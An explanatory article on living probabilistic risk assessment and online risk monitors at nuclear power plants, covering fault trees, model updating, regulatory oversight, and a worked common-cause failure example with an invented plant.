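# Living probabilistic risk assessment and online risk monitors in nuclear plant operations

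## Reactor risk studies and why they go out of date

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method of estimating how often a complex installation will have a serious accident and what sequences of events could lead to one. Engineers developed it for nuclear power plants in the 1970s, and outside the United States most of them call it probabilistic safety assessment. At first a PRA was a single large study in which a team modelled a plant, estimated its accident risk for an average year and published a report. Since the late 1980s many operators have kept the model up to date as the plant changes, a practice called living PRA. They solve the model with software called a risk monitor, which calculates the risk for the plant's current state, such as when one pump is dismantled and a valve is shut. Staff use the results to decide which maintenance can go ahead, which should wait, and how soon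 broken equipment must be returned to service.

### What a PRA contains

A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down because the fission products in its fuel keep decaying. If this heat is not removed, the fuel overheats and melts. Plants therefore have several safety systems to remove it, and most of these consist of two or more parallel "trains", each able to do the system's job alone. Because of this redundancy, a plant can lose one train and remain safe, and technicians can work on one train while the reactor runs.

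A PRA starts from initiating events, which are upsets that interrupt normal operation and require the safety systems to act, such as a broken cooling pipe or the loss of power from the grid. For example, a simplified plant might have electric pumps that normally draw power from the grid, two emergency diesel generators, A and B, and one more pump that runs on steam. If a storm brings down the grid connection, the reactor shuts down and both diesels should start. Either one is enough to run the electric pumps, which cool the core. If both diesels fail, the steam pump can still cool it. If the steam pump fails as well and nobody restores power in time, the core melts.

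An event tree shows this story as a branching diagram. It begins with the initiating event and forks at each safety system, with one branch for success and one for failure. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence that ends in either safe recovery or core damage. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, uses a parachute jump as an example in its risk glossary. In its diagram, the only sequence that ends badly is the one in which the main chute fails and then the reserve chute fails.

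The event tree shows that diesel power fails, but not why. To trace the causes, the analyst draws a fault tree, which works downwards from the system's failure. Diesel power fails only if diesel A *and* diesel B fail. Diesel B fails if it does not start, *or* stops running, *or* loses its cooling water, *or* is out of service for maintenance. The analyst stops at the level where failure data exist, and the items at that level are called basic events. Human errors, such as an operator leaving a switch in the wrong position after a test, are also basic events.

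Solving the two kinds of tree together yields minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the accident. In one cut set for the example plant, the grid fails, diesel A does not start, diesel B is out for maintenance, and the steam pump fails. If any one of these did not happen, the core would survive. In another, the grid fails, contaminated fuel stops both diesels, and the steam pump fails. Engineers call the loss of both diesels to a single cause a common-cause failure. Such failures are a large part of why two diesels are less reliable than a calculation that treats them as independent would suggest. The model of a real plant has far too many cut sets to list. *Cut Set Analysis* (Weglian, 2026), a tutorial for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US power industry's research body, explains that programs drop the least probable ones, so the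 total is approximate.

The core damage frequency (CDF) is the sum of the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage, and it estimates the number of such accidents per reactor-year. NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, an explanation for lay readers, describes the CDF as the result of a "Level 1" study. Loss of the grid connection is one initiating event, but it also causes another by stopping the normal supply of feedwater. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *PRA Nuclear Power Safety* warns that analysts must not count the same accident under both headings.

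A Level 2 study starts from core damage and estimates how often radioactivity escapes from the containment building. Its usual measure is the large early release frequency (LERF), which covers accidents that release a lot of radioactivity before people nearby can be protected. According to *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026), some countries define "large" by the amount released, such as 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, and others by the consequences, such as having to relocate people long term. A Level 3 study estimates the resulting harm to health and land, but operators seldom need it for daily decisions.

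The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's survey *Use and Development of Probabilistic Safety Assessments at Nuclear Facilities* (2020) gives core damage frequency (CDF) values from one in ten million to one in ten thousand per reactor-year. It advises caution in comparing them because some studies leave out fires, earthquakes and shutdown periods. The US objective is a CDF of no more than one in ten thousand and a large early release frequency (LERF) of no more than one in a hundred thousand.

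### An average over the year

All these figures are yearly averages. Suppose technicians take diesel B out of service for maintenance about four days a year. A conventional PRA assigns a probability of about 1 per cent that B is out for maintenance when the grid fails, and it applies that figure to every day of the year, although the true probability is one on those four days and zero on the rest.

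During those four days, only three failures in the cut set above are still needed: the grid, diesel A and the steam pump. If someone takes the steam pump apart in the same week, two are enough. The yearly average includes these days but dilutes them, and it weights them correctly only if outages overlap no more often than they would by chance. If planners routinely schedule work on diesel B and the steam pump together, and the analyst has multiplied the two small outage probabilities as if they were independent, the average is too low.

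How much risk rises depends heavily on which equipment is unavailable. *Plant Risk Status Information Management System* (Campbell, Ellison and colleagues, 1985) shows sample screens from a program for NRC inspectors. The screens give the factor by which core melt frequency (the older term for CDF) rises when a whole system is unavailable. The factor was 21,000 for emergency battery power; 280 for emergency AC power, which the diesels supply; 68 for emergency feedwater; and only 1.2 for the core flood system. This spread explains why the number of items out of service is a poor guide to risk, even though no operator would knowingly run for long without emergency battery power.

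Maintenance is only one reason a plant's risk changes. A plant's configuration is its state at a given moment: which equipment is in service, how the systems are lined up, and whether the reactor is at power or shut down. Weglian (2026), in *Configuration Risk Management*, lists planned maintenance, routine tests, breakdowns, changes of operating mode and changes in the environment as reasons for the risk to shift, and any of these can happen within hours. Severe weather, for example, makes grid failure more likely, and frost can block the thin pipes that connect instruments to the systems they measure.

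Average risk is the right figure for a regulator checking whether a plant meets a national target, or for an owner considering a third diesel generator. Someone planning a particular day's work needs the risk for that day. *Development and Application of an Operational Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) at Ontario Power Generation*, a paper on a Canadian utility's experience, draws this distinction. It treats the conversion from a time-averaged model to an instantaneous one as a separate task, along with the procedures that govern the instantaneous model's use.

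A PRA also goes out of date more slowly, over years, as owners replace pumps, reroute cables and rewrite emergency procedures. As operating experience accumulates, the industry-average failure rates used in the PRA turn out to be too high or too low for the plant. The NRC glossary notes that PRAs typically assume the constant failure rate of a component's middle life and do not usually model ageing explicitly, although failure rates tend to rise again as parts wear out. A model that fitted a plant at fifteen years old may therefore understate its risk at forty unless analysts add newer failure data.

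A risk study can go out of date when knowledge changes, even if the plant does not. After the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi accident, many countries widened their PRAs to cover more external hazards. The OECD NEA found, from results that countries reported for its 2020 survey, that the risk from fires and external events was comparable to or larger than the risk from failures inside the plant. Older studies that left out those hazards had therefore missed a substantial part of the total risk.

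Living PRA keeps the risk model up to date as the plant slowly changes, while a risk monitor accounts for rapid changes, such as equipment being taken out of service. The monitor depends on living PRA because it calculates risk by removing the unavailable equipment from a model of the plant, and that model must match the plant as it is now.

### Fixed limits on missing equipment

Operators had rules for unavailable equipment long before they had risk monitors. In the United States these rules are the technical specifications, a part of the operating licence that says which equipment must work in each operating mode. They set a completion time, also called an allowed outage time, for each item. If diesel B breaks down and staff don't restore it within that time, the plant must take further action, usually shutting down. American plants also use these periods for planned maintenance, taking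 equipment out of service while the reactor runs, as Weglian describes.

The specifications mostly deal with one item or one system at a time, because no one could write a sensible deadline for every combination. Just 50 components form 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible groups of three. The specifications do cover some obvious combinations, above all the loss of both trains of the same system, which has a much shorter limit. Combinations across different systems are harder to foresee. In the example plant, the rule for diesels and the separate rule for steam pumps could each be satisfied even when a diesel and a steam pump are disassembled on the same day.

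The sample screens that Campbell and colleagues published show a less obvious case. One of the pumps that inject water into the reactor at high pressure is out of service, which raises core melt frequency by a factor of 8.3. The program lists single failures that would now disable the entire injection system, and five of them lie outside the technical specifications. One is a valve in the cooling system of an electrical switchgear room. If it fails, the room loses its chilled water, and a second injection pump loses power as a result. Nobody who read the specification for the injection pumps would think to check that valve, but the fault trees include it because they trace each pump's needs through its power supply to the cooling of the switchgear room.

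The fixed limits are still useful because they are simple to follow and easy to enforce, and they do not depend on a model being right. But they give little information about the risk of a whole configuration.

### From one-off studies to risk monitors

The first full PRA of commercial reactors, the NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, covered two American plants. More plants got their own studies in the 1980s, and the results filled thick reports that only specialists could use. PRISIM, the program behind the 1985 screens, was meant for the NRC inspectors stationed at the plants, who were not PRA specialists.

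*PRISIM* (Fussell, Campbell and colleagues, 1986) describes the version of the program for its first plant, Arkansas Nuclear One Unit 1. It ran on an IBM personal computer with a 20-megabyte hard disk. An inspector marked the out-of-service components on a diagram, and within eight seconds the program gave the factor by which core melt frequency had risen above the plant's average. It also ranked those components by how much restoring them would reduce risk, and the remaining ones by how much losing them would increase it. In the worked example, one train of emergency feedwater and one train of cooling for the battery and switchgear rooms were out. The factor was 70, about the same as the earlier screens gave for the loss of the whole emergency feedwater system. The other train of room cooling ranked first among the remaining equipment, which told the inspector what to go and look at.

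PRISIM faced both kinds of staleness. It was built to deal with the hourly kind, but its developers were already revising the Arkansas version because the owner had changed the plant's design since the PRA. As a shortcut, the program kept only the failure scenarios that made up 85 per cent of total core melt frequency. Fussell and colleagues estimated that an inspector who used it daily would get a falsely reassuring answer once every three or four years, most probably when several components of the main safety systems were out together. Errors are to be expected then, because a scenario that needs four failures may be negligible on an average day, and so drop off the list, but matter a great deal when two of the four have already happened. Later programs have dealt with this by solving the model afresh or by keeping a longer list.

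PRISIM was for inspectors; the first risk monitors in operation at plants date from 1988, at Heysham 2 in north-west England and its sister station Torness in Scotland. San Onofre in California followed in 1994. In *Living PSA-Risk Monitoring*, Kafka (1997) called living PRA and risk monitoring the fastest-growing area of PRA application. OECD NEA's *CSNI Technical Opinion Papers* (2005) reported more than 110 risk monitors in operation worldwide by the end of 2003 and projected over 150 once those under development entered service.

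Later surveys are less exact. In 2020 the OECD NEA reported risk monitors at "a very large number of plants" in its member countries but gave no total. It reported that every Spanish nuclear plant uses one to manage maintenance at power, as the Spanish regulator requires. It also found that the users are typically engineers who advise plant management, not shift supervisors. In the United States, a federal maintenance rule, in force in its present form since 2000, made daily risk assessment routine. Gordon and colleagues report that many regulators now require operating plants to maintain the underlying risk models as living tools. Dang, Roewekamp and Bareith (2026), in *OECD/NEA Working Group on Risk Assessment (WGRISK)*, found that the role of PRA was growing in all 22 countries that answered a survey covering the situation in 2024.

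Torness is an example of the practice after more than thirty years. An inspector from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) visited in November 2022 to examine the station's risk monitor, ESOP, which Heysham 2 also uses. Sizewell B, the third British station with a monitor, has a different one. According to ONR's *Torness* (2023), control room operators and work planners used ESOP confidently every day to comply with the station's operating limits, to plan work and, in some of the cases the inspector sampled, to justify more time for a repair. The inspector gave the station a green rating. But the software had known faults, and partly because of them the station was not using its most recent PRA model for decisions. ONR wanted this fixed promptly because an ageing plant breaks down more often and its staff will need the monitor more.

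## Keeping the plant model current

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Living probabilistic safety assessment (LPSA)* (1999) is a widely used guide to living PRA. It defines a living PRA as one that is updated to match the plant's current design and operation, and documented so that a reader can trace each part of the model to plant information or, where none exists, to an assumption the analysts made.

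Updating the model depends on that documentation. When technicians replace a valve, the analyst has to find every place where the model relied on the old one, and can't tell whether the change affects a number whose source is unexplained. Documenting assumptions is just as important. For a plant with three steam generators, analysts commonly assume that a tube always ruptures in the same one. In the model, that generator's rupture frequency is then three times too high, and the other two have a frequency of zero. Anyone who later uses the model to rank equipment by importance will get a distorted list unless the assumption is on record.

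The IAEA therefore recommends an analysis file for every part of the study, which the plant keeps under document control for its whole life. The file should be complete enough for another specialist to rebuild that part of the model. It includes some information that is in no plant document, such as what analysts saw while walking through the building or learned from watching operators train on the simulator.

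Many early PRAs needed major rework to meet this standard. Analysts had simplified them to suit the computers of the time, and some studies left out common-cause failures or human errors made before an accident begins. The IAEA considered such studies unsuitable as a basis for risk monitors.

### The update cycle

The cycle starts with collecting changes. The plant needs a rule that requires staff to send every design change, new operating procedure and new maintenance practice to the PRA group. The group reviews failure records and watches for new analytical methods and for accidents elsewhere that the model would not have predicted. Borssele, a Dutch plant with one reactor, also lets anyone who works there report differences between the model and the plant by entering a "modelnote" in a database, according to *A Plant's Perspective on a Full Scope PSA Update* (Roose, Schoonakker and colleagues,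 2014).

Before recalculating anything, an analyst then screens each change against the model's assumptions and data. The IAEA allows three outcomes. If a change, such as new paint in the diesel building, has no bearing on the model, the analyst only logs it. If it matters only a little, the analyst logs it and holds it for the next update. A change that could shift the results, such as rerouting the cooling water so that both diesels depend on one pipe, calls for an immediate update.

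The log matters because modifications that are each too minor to justify a new model may together require one. The NRC's inspection guidance, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Configuration Control* (2024), tells inspectors to check that operators evaluate this cumulative effect and do not leave items unresolved in the log for years.

Before changing the model, the analyst may need new engineering calculations. If a replacement pump delivers less water than the old one, one pump may no longer be enough to cool the core, and the event tree would then need a different definition of success. The analyst then edits the trees and the data, solves the whole model again and looks for results that make no sense. At Borssele, the plant's analysts and their consultants reviewed the leading cut sets together to judge whether each described a believable accident. As Roose and colleagues point out, this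 review cannot reveal a cut set that is missing or wrongly ranked far down the list. To reduce that problem, they compared the PRA's cut sets with those from the risk monitor's version of the model.

An update goes through the same quality checks as the original study. Analysts record the reason for each change, store the previous version and tell the people whose work depends on the results. American plants call the approved version the model of record. Analysts may also keep a working model with later changes, which can take some time to reach the model of record.

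The last step is to release the revised PRA to the risk monitor. The IAEA advises updating the monitor as often as the PRA. This can take considerable work, because many monitors run a converted version of the PRA. At Borssele, analysts had built part of the conversion by hand. When international reviewers examined the revised PRA in April 2013, the monitor still had the old model.

### Updating a failure probability

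Most updates to a PRA's data combine industry-average failure rates, which may not fit the plant, with the plant's own records, which contain few failures. Bayes' theorem gives a way to weigh the two.

Suppose industry experience suggests that a diesel generator fails to start about 3 times in 100 attempts. The analyst expresses this as a beta distribution, a curve over all possible values of the failure probability, with parameters 1.5 and 48.5. Its mean is 1.5/(1.5 + 48.5), or 0.03. The parameters are roughly equivalent to having already seen 1.5 failures and 48.5 successes, so the industry evidence counts as 50 attempts.

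The plant's records then show 4 failures in 100 attempts. The analyst adds the 4 failures to the first parameter and the 96 successes to the second:

- prior: beta(1.5, 48.5), mean 1.5/50 = 0.030
- plant data: 4 failures in 100 demands, or 0.040
- posterior: beta(5.5, 144.5), mean 5.5/150 ≈ 0.037

The result lies between the industry figure and the plant's own, but closer to the plant's because its 100 attempts outweigh the industry figure's 50. The standard deviation falls from about 0.024 to 0.015, so the estimate is more certain. For failures that develop over time, such as a diesel that starts and then stops, analysts use the same method to estimate failures per hour, with a gamma distribution.

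This small change adds 22 per cent to the frequency of every cut set in which one diesel fails to start. Where both diesels fail to start independently, the factor applies twice, so the frequency rises by 49 per cent.

### Inferring failure rates from sensors

The updated failure probability still doesn't account for wear. A diesel generator with a worn bearing keeps the same probability until it has failed often enough to change the average, which can take years because safety equipment rarely fails.

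Some researchers have tried to replace the average with an estimate based on the condition of the individual machine. Sensors record vibration, temperature or motor current, and a model of wear converts the readings into a probability that the machine will fail within a given period. That probability replaces the generic value in the fault tree. The cut sets stay the same, but their frequencies change with the equipment's condition. For instance, if diesel B's estimated probability of failing to start were 0.10 instead of the updated average of 0.037, every cut set containing that failure would be 2.7 times as frequent.

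Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, developed a version of this in the 2010s called the "enhanced risk monitor". It focused mainly on small advanced reactors, whose novel components have little failure history. The laboratory tried the method on a simplified plant model with simulated wear. Idaho National Laboratory has worked on existing reactors. Its researchers describe a component's health as a margin, the distance between its present condition and the condition at which it would fail, and combine these margins through the plant's fault trees.

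Neither method appears to be in routine use for plant PRAs. The NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessments and Emergent Work Control* (2026), the current inspection procedure, directs inspectors to data notebooks, repeated failures and updated industry failure rates, but has no item on rates inferred from sensors. One obstacle is that the wear model needs testing against real failures, which are scarce. That scarcity is also why the averages move slowly.

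### How often to update

The IAEA judged continuous updating impracticable because it would need too many staff and because so many versions of the model and its documents would be hard to control. It advised plants to update as often as accuracy requires and to assess every change within a year. Even if nothing urgent arises, a plant should audit the updating process and formally amend the PRA every three years. The work needs at least one dedicated engineer at the plant, supported by an outside team, or an in-house group of perhaps four to seven specialists. For comparison, building a Level 1 PRA for full-power operation takes 96 to 200 person-months.

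Practice varies far more than this advice suggests. In April 2013 the Swedish nuclear regulator and a group of Nordic PRA users held a workshop in Stockholm for operators, regulators, consultants and researchers. Nyman, Hellström and Olofsson (2014), in *Experiences gained from a Living PSA workshop*, reported that the participants did not agree on what "living PSA" meant. Updates were commonly four to six years apart, though most participants thought two to four years appropriate. In some countries, operators updated the PRA only for the general safety review that a plant undergoes every eight to ten years. Nyman and colleagues took such a long interval as a sign that neither the operator nor the regulator used the model much.

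Review practices differed just as widely. Some regulators did not examine the PRA at all, others examined it in great detail, and some had built their own models for comparison. The workshop also found that most guidance covered the review of a complete PRA and gave little help to reviewers of an update, who have to decide whether to check only the changes or also the old assumptions around them. Participants considered the 1999 IAEA guide too old and too general.

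Paks, a Hungarian plant with four reactors, is among the plants that update their PRA most often. Its analysts update the models, data and documents every year as necessary, according to Bareith (2018) in *Review of Probabilistic Safety Assessment as Part of the Periodic Safety Review*. The operator sends the complete electronic model to the regulator after each update. In the decade before the ten-yearly safety review in 2017, the regulator also commissioned detailed independent reviews of the full-power PRA and the shutdown PRA, and the operator made the improvements they called for. The 2017 review therefore needed only a high-level check of the methods.

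### The American rules

The most explicit US requirement to keep a PRA current applies to few reactors. Paragraph (h) of 10 CFR 50.71 (eCFR, *Maintenance of records, making of reports*) binds only holders of a combined licence, a newer type that authorises both construction and operation. Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia are licensed this way. The holder must have a Level 1 and a Level 2 PRA by the time it first loads fuel, then maintain the PRA and upgrade it every four years until the plant permanently closes.

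Each upgrade must cover the initiating events and operating modes for which an NRC-endorsed standard was in effect one year earlier. The required scope therefore grows as engineers agree on how to analyse more hazards. By the time the holder applies to renew the licence, the PRA must cover all modes and all initiating events.

Older plants must meet specific requirements for keeping their PRA current when they adopt programmes that use it to give them more freedom. A plant that sorts its equipment by risk to decide how strictly to treat it must review plant changes and operating experience at least once every two refuelling outages, and update the PRA as appropriate. A plant that calculates its own repair deadlines must update the model at least every two refuelling cycles, and correct any error that significantly affects those deadlines as soon as practicable. American reactors usually refuel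 every 18 to 24 months, so two cycles last three to four years. The risk-based fire protection programme requires assessments that match the plant as built, operated and maintained, but sets no similar fixed interval for updating them.

Regulatory Guide 1.200 describes how an operator can show that its PRA is good enough for such uses. It is guidance, so an operator may propose another way. The guide covers the PRA's scope, level of detail, technical quality and how closely it represents the actual plant. For technical quality it relies, with some exceptions, on a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society. Operators show that they meet the standard through peer review, in which engineers outside the team that built the model check it against the requirements. The guide's first edition allowed an industry peer review as an alternative to the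 standard, but later editions call for both.

The standard separates PRA maintenance, which broadly means updating the existing model to match the plant, from a PRA upgrade, which introduces a new method or significantly extends the model. Only an upgrade needs a new peer review, limited to the part that changed. An operator can therefore avoid a review by classifying a change as maintenance, and the NRC tells inspectors to check how operators have classified their changes.

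### A thorough review at Borssele

Borssele had maintained what it called a living PRA since the mid-1990s and had used a risk monitor since 1998. It made a major update when the results changed significantly or a licence application required one, and a minor update in all other cases. It had heavily revised its fire and flood analyses, but the Level 2 part had changed little since the early 1990s. The Dutch regulator doubted that this part was still state of the art, so in 2009 it asked the IAEA to send a review team.

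Nine experts spent two weeks on the PRA in September 2010 and raised 134 issues. They later found 29 of these not applicable and rated only three as high priority and 49 as medium. The team concluded that the PRA was suitable for its uses. The IAEA normally lets the plant decide which recommendations to follow, but the regulator ordered the operator to resolve them all.

An old limitation can survive years of updating. The original analysts modelled common-cause failures only for the most important systems, because the software took too long to solve a larger model. The new model has well over 2,000 common-cause events. The analysis of human errors had a similar limitation. In 2006 analysts studied the 25 most important operator actions in detail, but later model changes altered which actions were in the top 25. The team therefore analysed almost 200 actions, including ones that matter only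 in particular configurations.

Some results changed considerably. New calculations showed fewer ways to prevent core damage after a small leak of reactor coolant, which became the largest contributor at about 10 per cent of core damage frequency (CDF). The estimated probability of the site flooding fell significantly after consultants applied the method that the Dutch government uses for dikes. However, adding detail did not always make the model more realistic. Roose and colleagues noticed that the PRA tended to become more pessimistic with each major revision. For instance, the new method for human errors gave no credit for repairing failed equipment. The team restored that credit in one scenario after confirming that spare parts were available and interviewing maintenance staff.

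The work took several person-years and involved three consultancies. When seven of the experts returned in April 2013, they found every high-priority issue resolved. There were still 32 open issues, some of them new and most of them minor. Borssele's PRA was in daily use and regularly maintained, yet it contained parts that nobody had properly re-examined for well over a decade, which supports the workshop's complaint about vague terminology.

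### What the NRC found

The NRC calls the upkeep of the model "PRA configuration control", and until recently it seldom checked it. The agency examined a PRA when approving a new use for it, but acknowledged that no later inspection checked that the model still matched the plant. A working group set up in 2021 visited eight sites to see how operators maintained their models. The visits were voluntary, so plants with weaker upkeep may have been less likely to take part.

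Zoulis (2023), in *Summary of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff Observations*, reported that the operators were doing well enough to support their risk-based programmes. Most had a reliable process for design changes, using a checklist to involve the PRA engineers. Information about operations, maintenance and events at other plants was shared less formally, and often reached the PRA group only because an engineer knew whom to ask or had heard about a problem at an industry meeting.

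This problem affected failure data. At one site the data notebook listed two failures of the emergency diesel generators, but the operator had reported six to an industry database for the same period. Some of the other four may not have met the PRA's definition of a failure, but nobody had recorded why they were left out. In the worked example above, with 100 attempts, two failures would give an updated probability of 0.023 and six would give 0.050. The diesels would look better than the industry average with two failures and much worse with six.

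Another plant had last updated its data in 2016. Its stated reasons were that staff had been busy introducing calculated repair deadlines and risk-based equipment categories, and that data updates typically make little difference to the results. The first reason is awkward because both programmes depend on the PRA.

Screening also let some changes through. One operator replaced a feedwater valve with an identical one and, following its own procedure, did not review the change for its effect on the PRA. The NRC team reviewed it and found that the model had never included the valve's failure to close, with no recorded reason for the omission. The replacement had changed nothing, but a review could have revealed the omission. Another operator had added two diesel generators whose control system normally required both to run. The PRA counted one as sufficient, which was possible only if staff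 overrode the controller, but the model did not include controller failure or staff error.

Operators also did not always examine events at other plants. In 2012 the NRC warned the industry about a fault in which a plant loses one of the three phases of its grid supply. One of the operators visited had never assessed the implications for its PRA. Another had found only a small effect on CDF but had not checked the effect on its repair deadlines, although its procedures allowed a single grid source to feed several trains of equipment.

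The NRC issued optional guidance for inspectors in January 2024. Felts and Franovich, in *Establishment of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Configuration Control Inspection Cross-Regional Panels*, set up panels to ensure that the agency's regional offices treated similar findings alike. In May 2026 the NRC added checks of the PRA to its routine inspections as part of a wider revision that its staff expected to cut direct inspection hours by 38 per cent. The May version recommended a fixed number of checks, but since September the NRC has let inspectors decide when plant changes justify a closer look.

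Inspectors also have to decide when an out-of-date model becomes a violation. A discussion paper on file at the NRC gives the example of a utility whose procedures require it to maintain configuration control of its PRA. Under a strict reading of those procedures, the utility could be in breach as soon as it completes a plant change that its analysts have not yet evaluated, even though every living PRA lags behind the plant to some extent. The current inspection procedure allows for recent changes that may not be in the model of record yet. Inspectors check that the operator is tracking and evaluating these changes, and that the model has been updated for older ones.

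## Calculating the risk of today's plant configuration

Even an up-to-date PRA describes an average year. To find the risk on a particular day, analysts remove the averages from the model and let staff enter which equipment is running, dismantled or broken. The risk monitor then solves the altered model and compares the result with the baseline CDF, calculated with no equipment out of service.

### Converting the model

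Analysts first remove the average maintenance probabilities, such as the 1 per cent chance that a diesel generator is out of service. In *Modelling and data prerequisites for specific applications of PSA* (1994), the IAEA advised building the model so that analysts can set these probabilities to zero, because the monitor's user enters which equipment is out.

Analysts then link, or "map", each item of equipment to the basic events it affects. As Weglian explains, the program sets each of these events to TRUE, FALSE or a new probability before it solves the model again. TRUE means the failure has happened, as when diesel A has been taken apart. FALSE means the failure cannot happen, as when a pump is already running and so cannot fail to start. The program uses a new probability when conditions only make an event more or less likely, such as a storm that raises the chance of grid failure.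 One item can affect several events. Closing a cooling-water valve for repair, for example, may disable both a diesel and a pump, and the map has to include both.

Other changes concern how a system is lined up. Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps, one running and one on standby, and operators swap them every month. To save work, the original analysts may have assumed that pump 1 always runs. Their model then includes an event for pump 2 failing to start but none for pump 1, so its results are wrong every other month. Analysts add the missing event and a switch, known as a house event, that selects the line-up in use today. The IAEA's current safety guide, *Development and Application of Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2024), recommends removing all such asymmetries. Analysts also need to review the rescue actions assumed in the PRA, because some may depend on equipment that is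 out of service today.

For some programs, analysts also have to merge the many event trees and fault trees of an ordinary PRA into one large, logically equivalent fault tree, called a top logic model. They then check that the monitor gives the same results as the PRA for all likely configurations.

RiskWatcher, a monitor from the Swedish firm RiskSpectrum, avoids most of the manual conversion that Borssele needed. According to an article in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, analysts put the switches into the PRA itself and a compiler translates the whole model for the monitor, so they maintain only one model. The software also distinguishes updates that reflect a change to the plant from those that correct the model, so a new pump does not change the calculated risk for the days before it was installed.

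### An invented plant

This example uses an invented plant, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short. The plant has two emergency diesels, A and B, but no steam-driven pump. If the grid connection and both diesels fail, the core melts unless staff restore power in time.

- loss of grid power: 0.03 per year
- independent failure of each diesel: 0.03
- common-cause failure of both diesels: 0.001
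- power not restored in time: 0.1
- all other accident sequences: 1.43 × 10⁻⁵ per year

With nothing out of service, both diesels fail either through two separate faults (0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009) or through one shared cause (0.001). The baseline CDF is therefore:

0.03 × (0.0009 + 0.001) × 0.1 + 1.43 × 10⁻⁵ = 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ per year

This is one accident in 50,000 reactor-years. Although the shared cause is rare, it contributes slightly more than the two separate faults.

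Now technicians take diesel A out for planned maintenance. The plant loses all diesel power if B fails, which has a probability of 0.03 + 0.001. The shared cause stays in the sum because something like contaminated fuel would still stop B:

0.03 × 0.031 × 0.1 + 1.43 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 1.07 × 10⁻⁴ per year

The risk is now 5.4 times the baseline. If the analysts had forgotten to remove B's average maintenance probability of 1 per cent, B's calculated failure probability would be 0.041 and the CDF would be 28 per cent too high. The calculation would include the chance that B is also out for maintenance, although the control room staff know that it is not.

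### Why a broken diesel is worse than a dismantled one

If diesel A is out because it failed a test, the CDF is higher still, even though the plant has lost the same machine. In 1,000 attempts to start, A fails about 31 times: 30 times from a fault of its own and once from a cause that also stops B. When staff find A failed, there is therefore a 1 in 31 chance that B has failed too. In the other 30 cases, B has its usual 3 per cent chance of failing:

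1/31 + (30/31 × 0.03) ≈ 0.061

B's failure probability has roughly doubled, and the CDF rises to about 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ per year, ten times the baseline. Planned maintenance on A does not raise B's failure probability, because the decision to service A carries no information about B. But if the technicians opened A and found a cracked part of a type that B also contains, they would have to treat the outage as a failure.

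| Configuration | Probability of no diesel power | CDF per year | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both diesels available | 0.0019 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| A in planned maintenance | 0.031 | 1.07 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.4 |
| A found failed | 0.061 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 10 |
| Both diesels out | 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻³ | 150 |

*Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* (Bäckström, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how RiskSpectrum's programs handle these cases. A setting called "No CCF" marks only A's own failure as having happened and leaves the common-cause probability at 0.001, which suits planned maintenance. "Conditional CCF" raises the common-cause probability to the fraction of A's failures that have a shared cause, here 0.001/0.031, or 3.2 per cent. "Full CCF" treats every common-cause failure involving A as having happened, so both diesels are certain to fail, as in the last row of the table. Bäckström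 and colleagues consider this setting too pessimistic when one component breaks, but useful for calculating the effect of losing a whole system.

The first version of RiskWatcher treated every outage as planned maintenance. In the hypothetical plant, this assumption would understate the risk after a failure by nearly half.

Staff usually have to choose a setting before anyone knows why the diesel failed. If they cannot rule out a shared cause, RiskWatcher lets them record that the failure might affect other components. The calculated risk may then be too high for the plant to keep running, which gives them a reason not to record that possibility. The software therefore lets them enter a successful test of the related components, after which it returns to the "No CCF" calculation. In the invented plant, starting B successfully would bring the CDF back from 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.07 × 10⁻⁴.

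NRC analysts follow the opposite rule when they assess a failure after the event. Under the NRC's handbook for these assessments, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a successful test of the second diesel does not reduce the common-cause probability. B would normally pass a test even after A has failed, because shared failures are rare. If analysts gave credit for that result, they would overlook the small chance that the same poor maintenance or design error could have disabled both diesels. The rules differ because operators need to know the risk from now on, while the NRC wants to know how serious the underlying problem was. Even for operators, though, one successful start is weak evidence against a cause that develops slowly, such as deteriorating fuel.

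### Estimating shared failures

The invented plant uses the simplest common-cause model, the beta factor, in which a shared cause always disables the whole group. With three or more components, a shared cause may disable only some of them. Most American models therefore use either alpha factors or a related method called multiple Greek letters. An alpha factor is the fraction of failure events that involve exactly a given number of components:

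αₖ = (events in which exactly k components fail) / (all failure events)

Suppose that in 100 failure events among groups of three diesels, 96 involved one diesel, 3 involved two and 1 involved all three. The alpha factors are then 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01. If each diesel has a total failure probability of 0.03, the chance of losing all three is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁴. Treating the failures as independent would give 0.03³, or 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, about one-thirteenth as much. Almost all of the difference comes from the single event that disabled all three.

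Common-cause events are scarce, so the factors are uncertain. The NRC counted 341 in its database for 1989 to 2021, across all types of equipment. Its current factors start from a single prior that combines every component, failure mode and cause, which may be too high for some equipment and too low for others. The agency planned to switch in 2026 to separate priors for pumps, valves, strainers, diesels and other equipment. It recommends against cause-specific factors for most assessments, partly because the causes recorded in the database do not match the kinds of mistake that inspectors find.

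The uncertainty is even larger where two reactors on one site have similar equipment. A preliminary NRC review found that only about 10 per cent of the common-cause events involved similar components at different units. Until it has better estimates, the agency tells its analysts to multiply the usual factors by 0.1 for common-cause failures across units and to test how much the result depends on that choice.

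### Solving the model again

The most reliable way to find the day's CDF is to solve the whole model again for each configuration. Speed was once a serious obstacle to this. In 1994 the IAEA wanted an online system to respond within three to five minutes, and some programs used shortcuts to do so.

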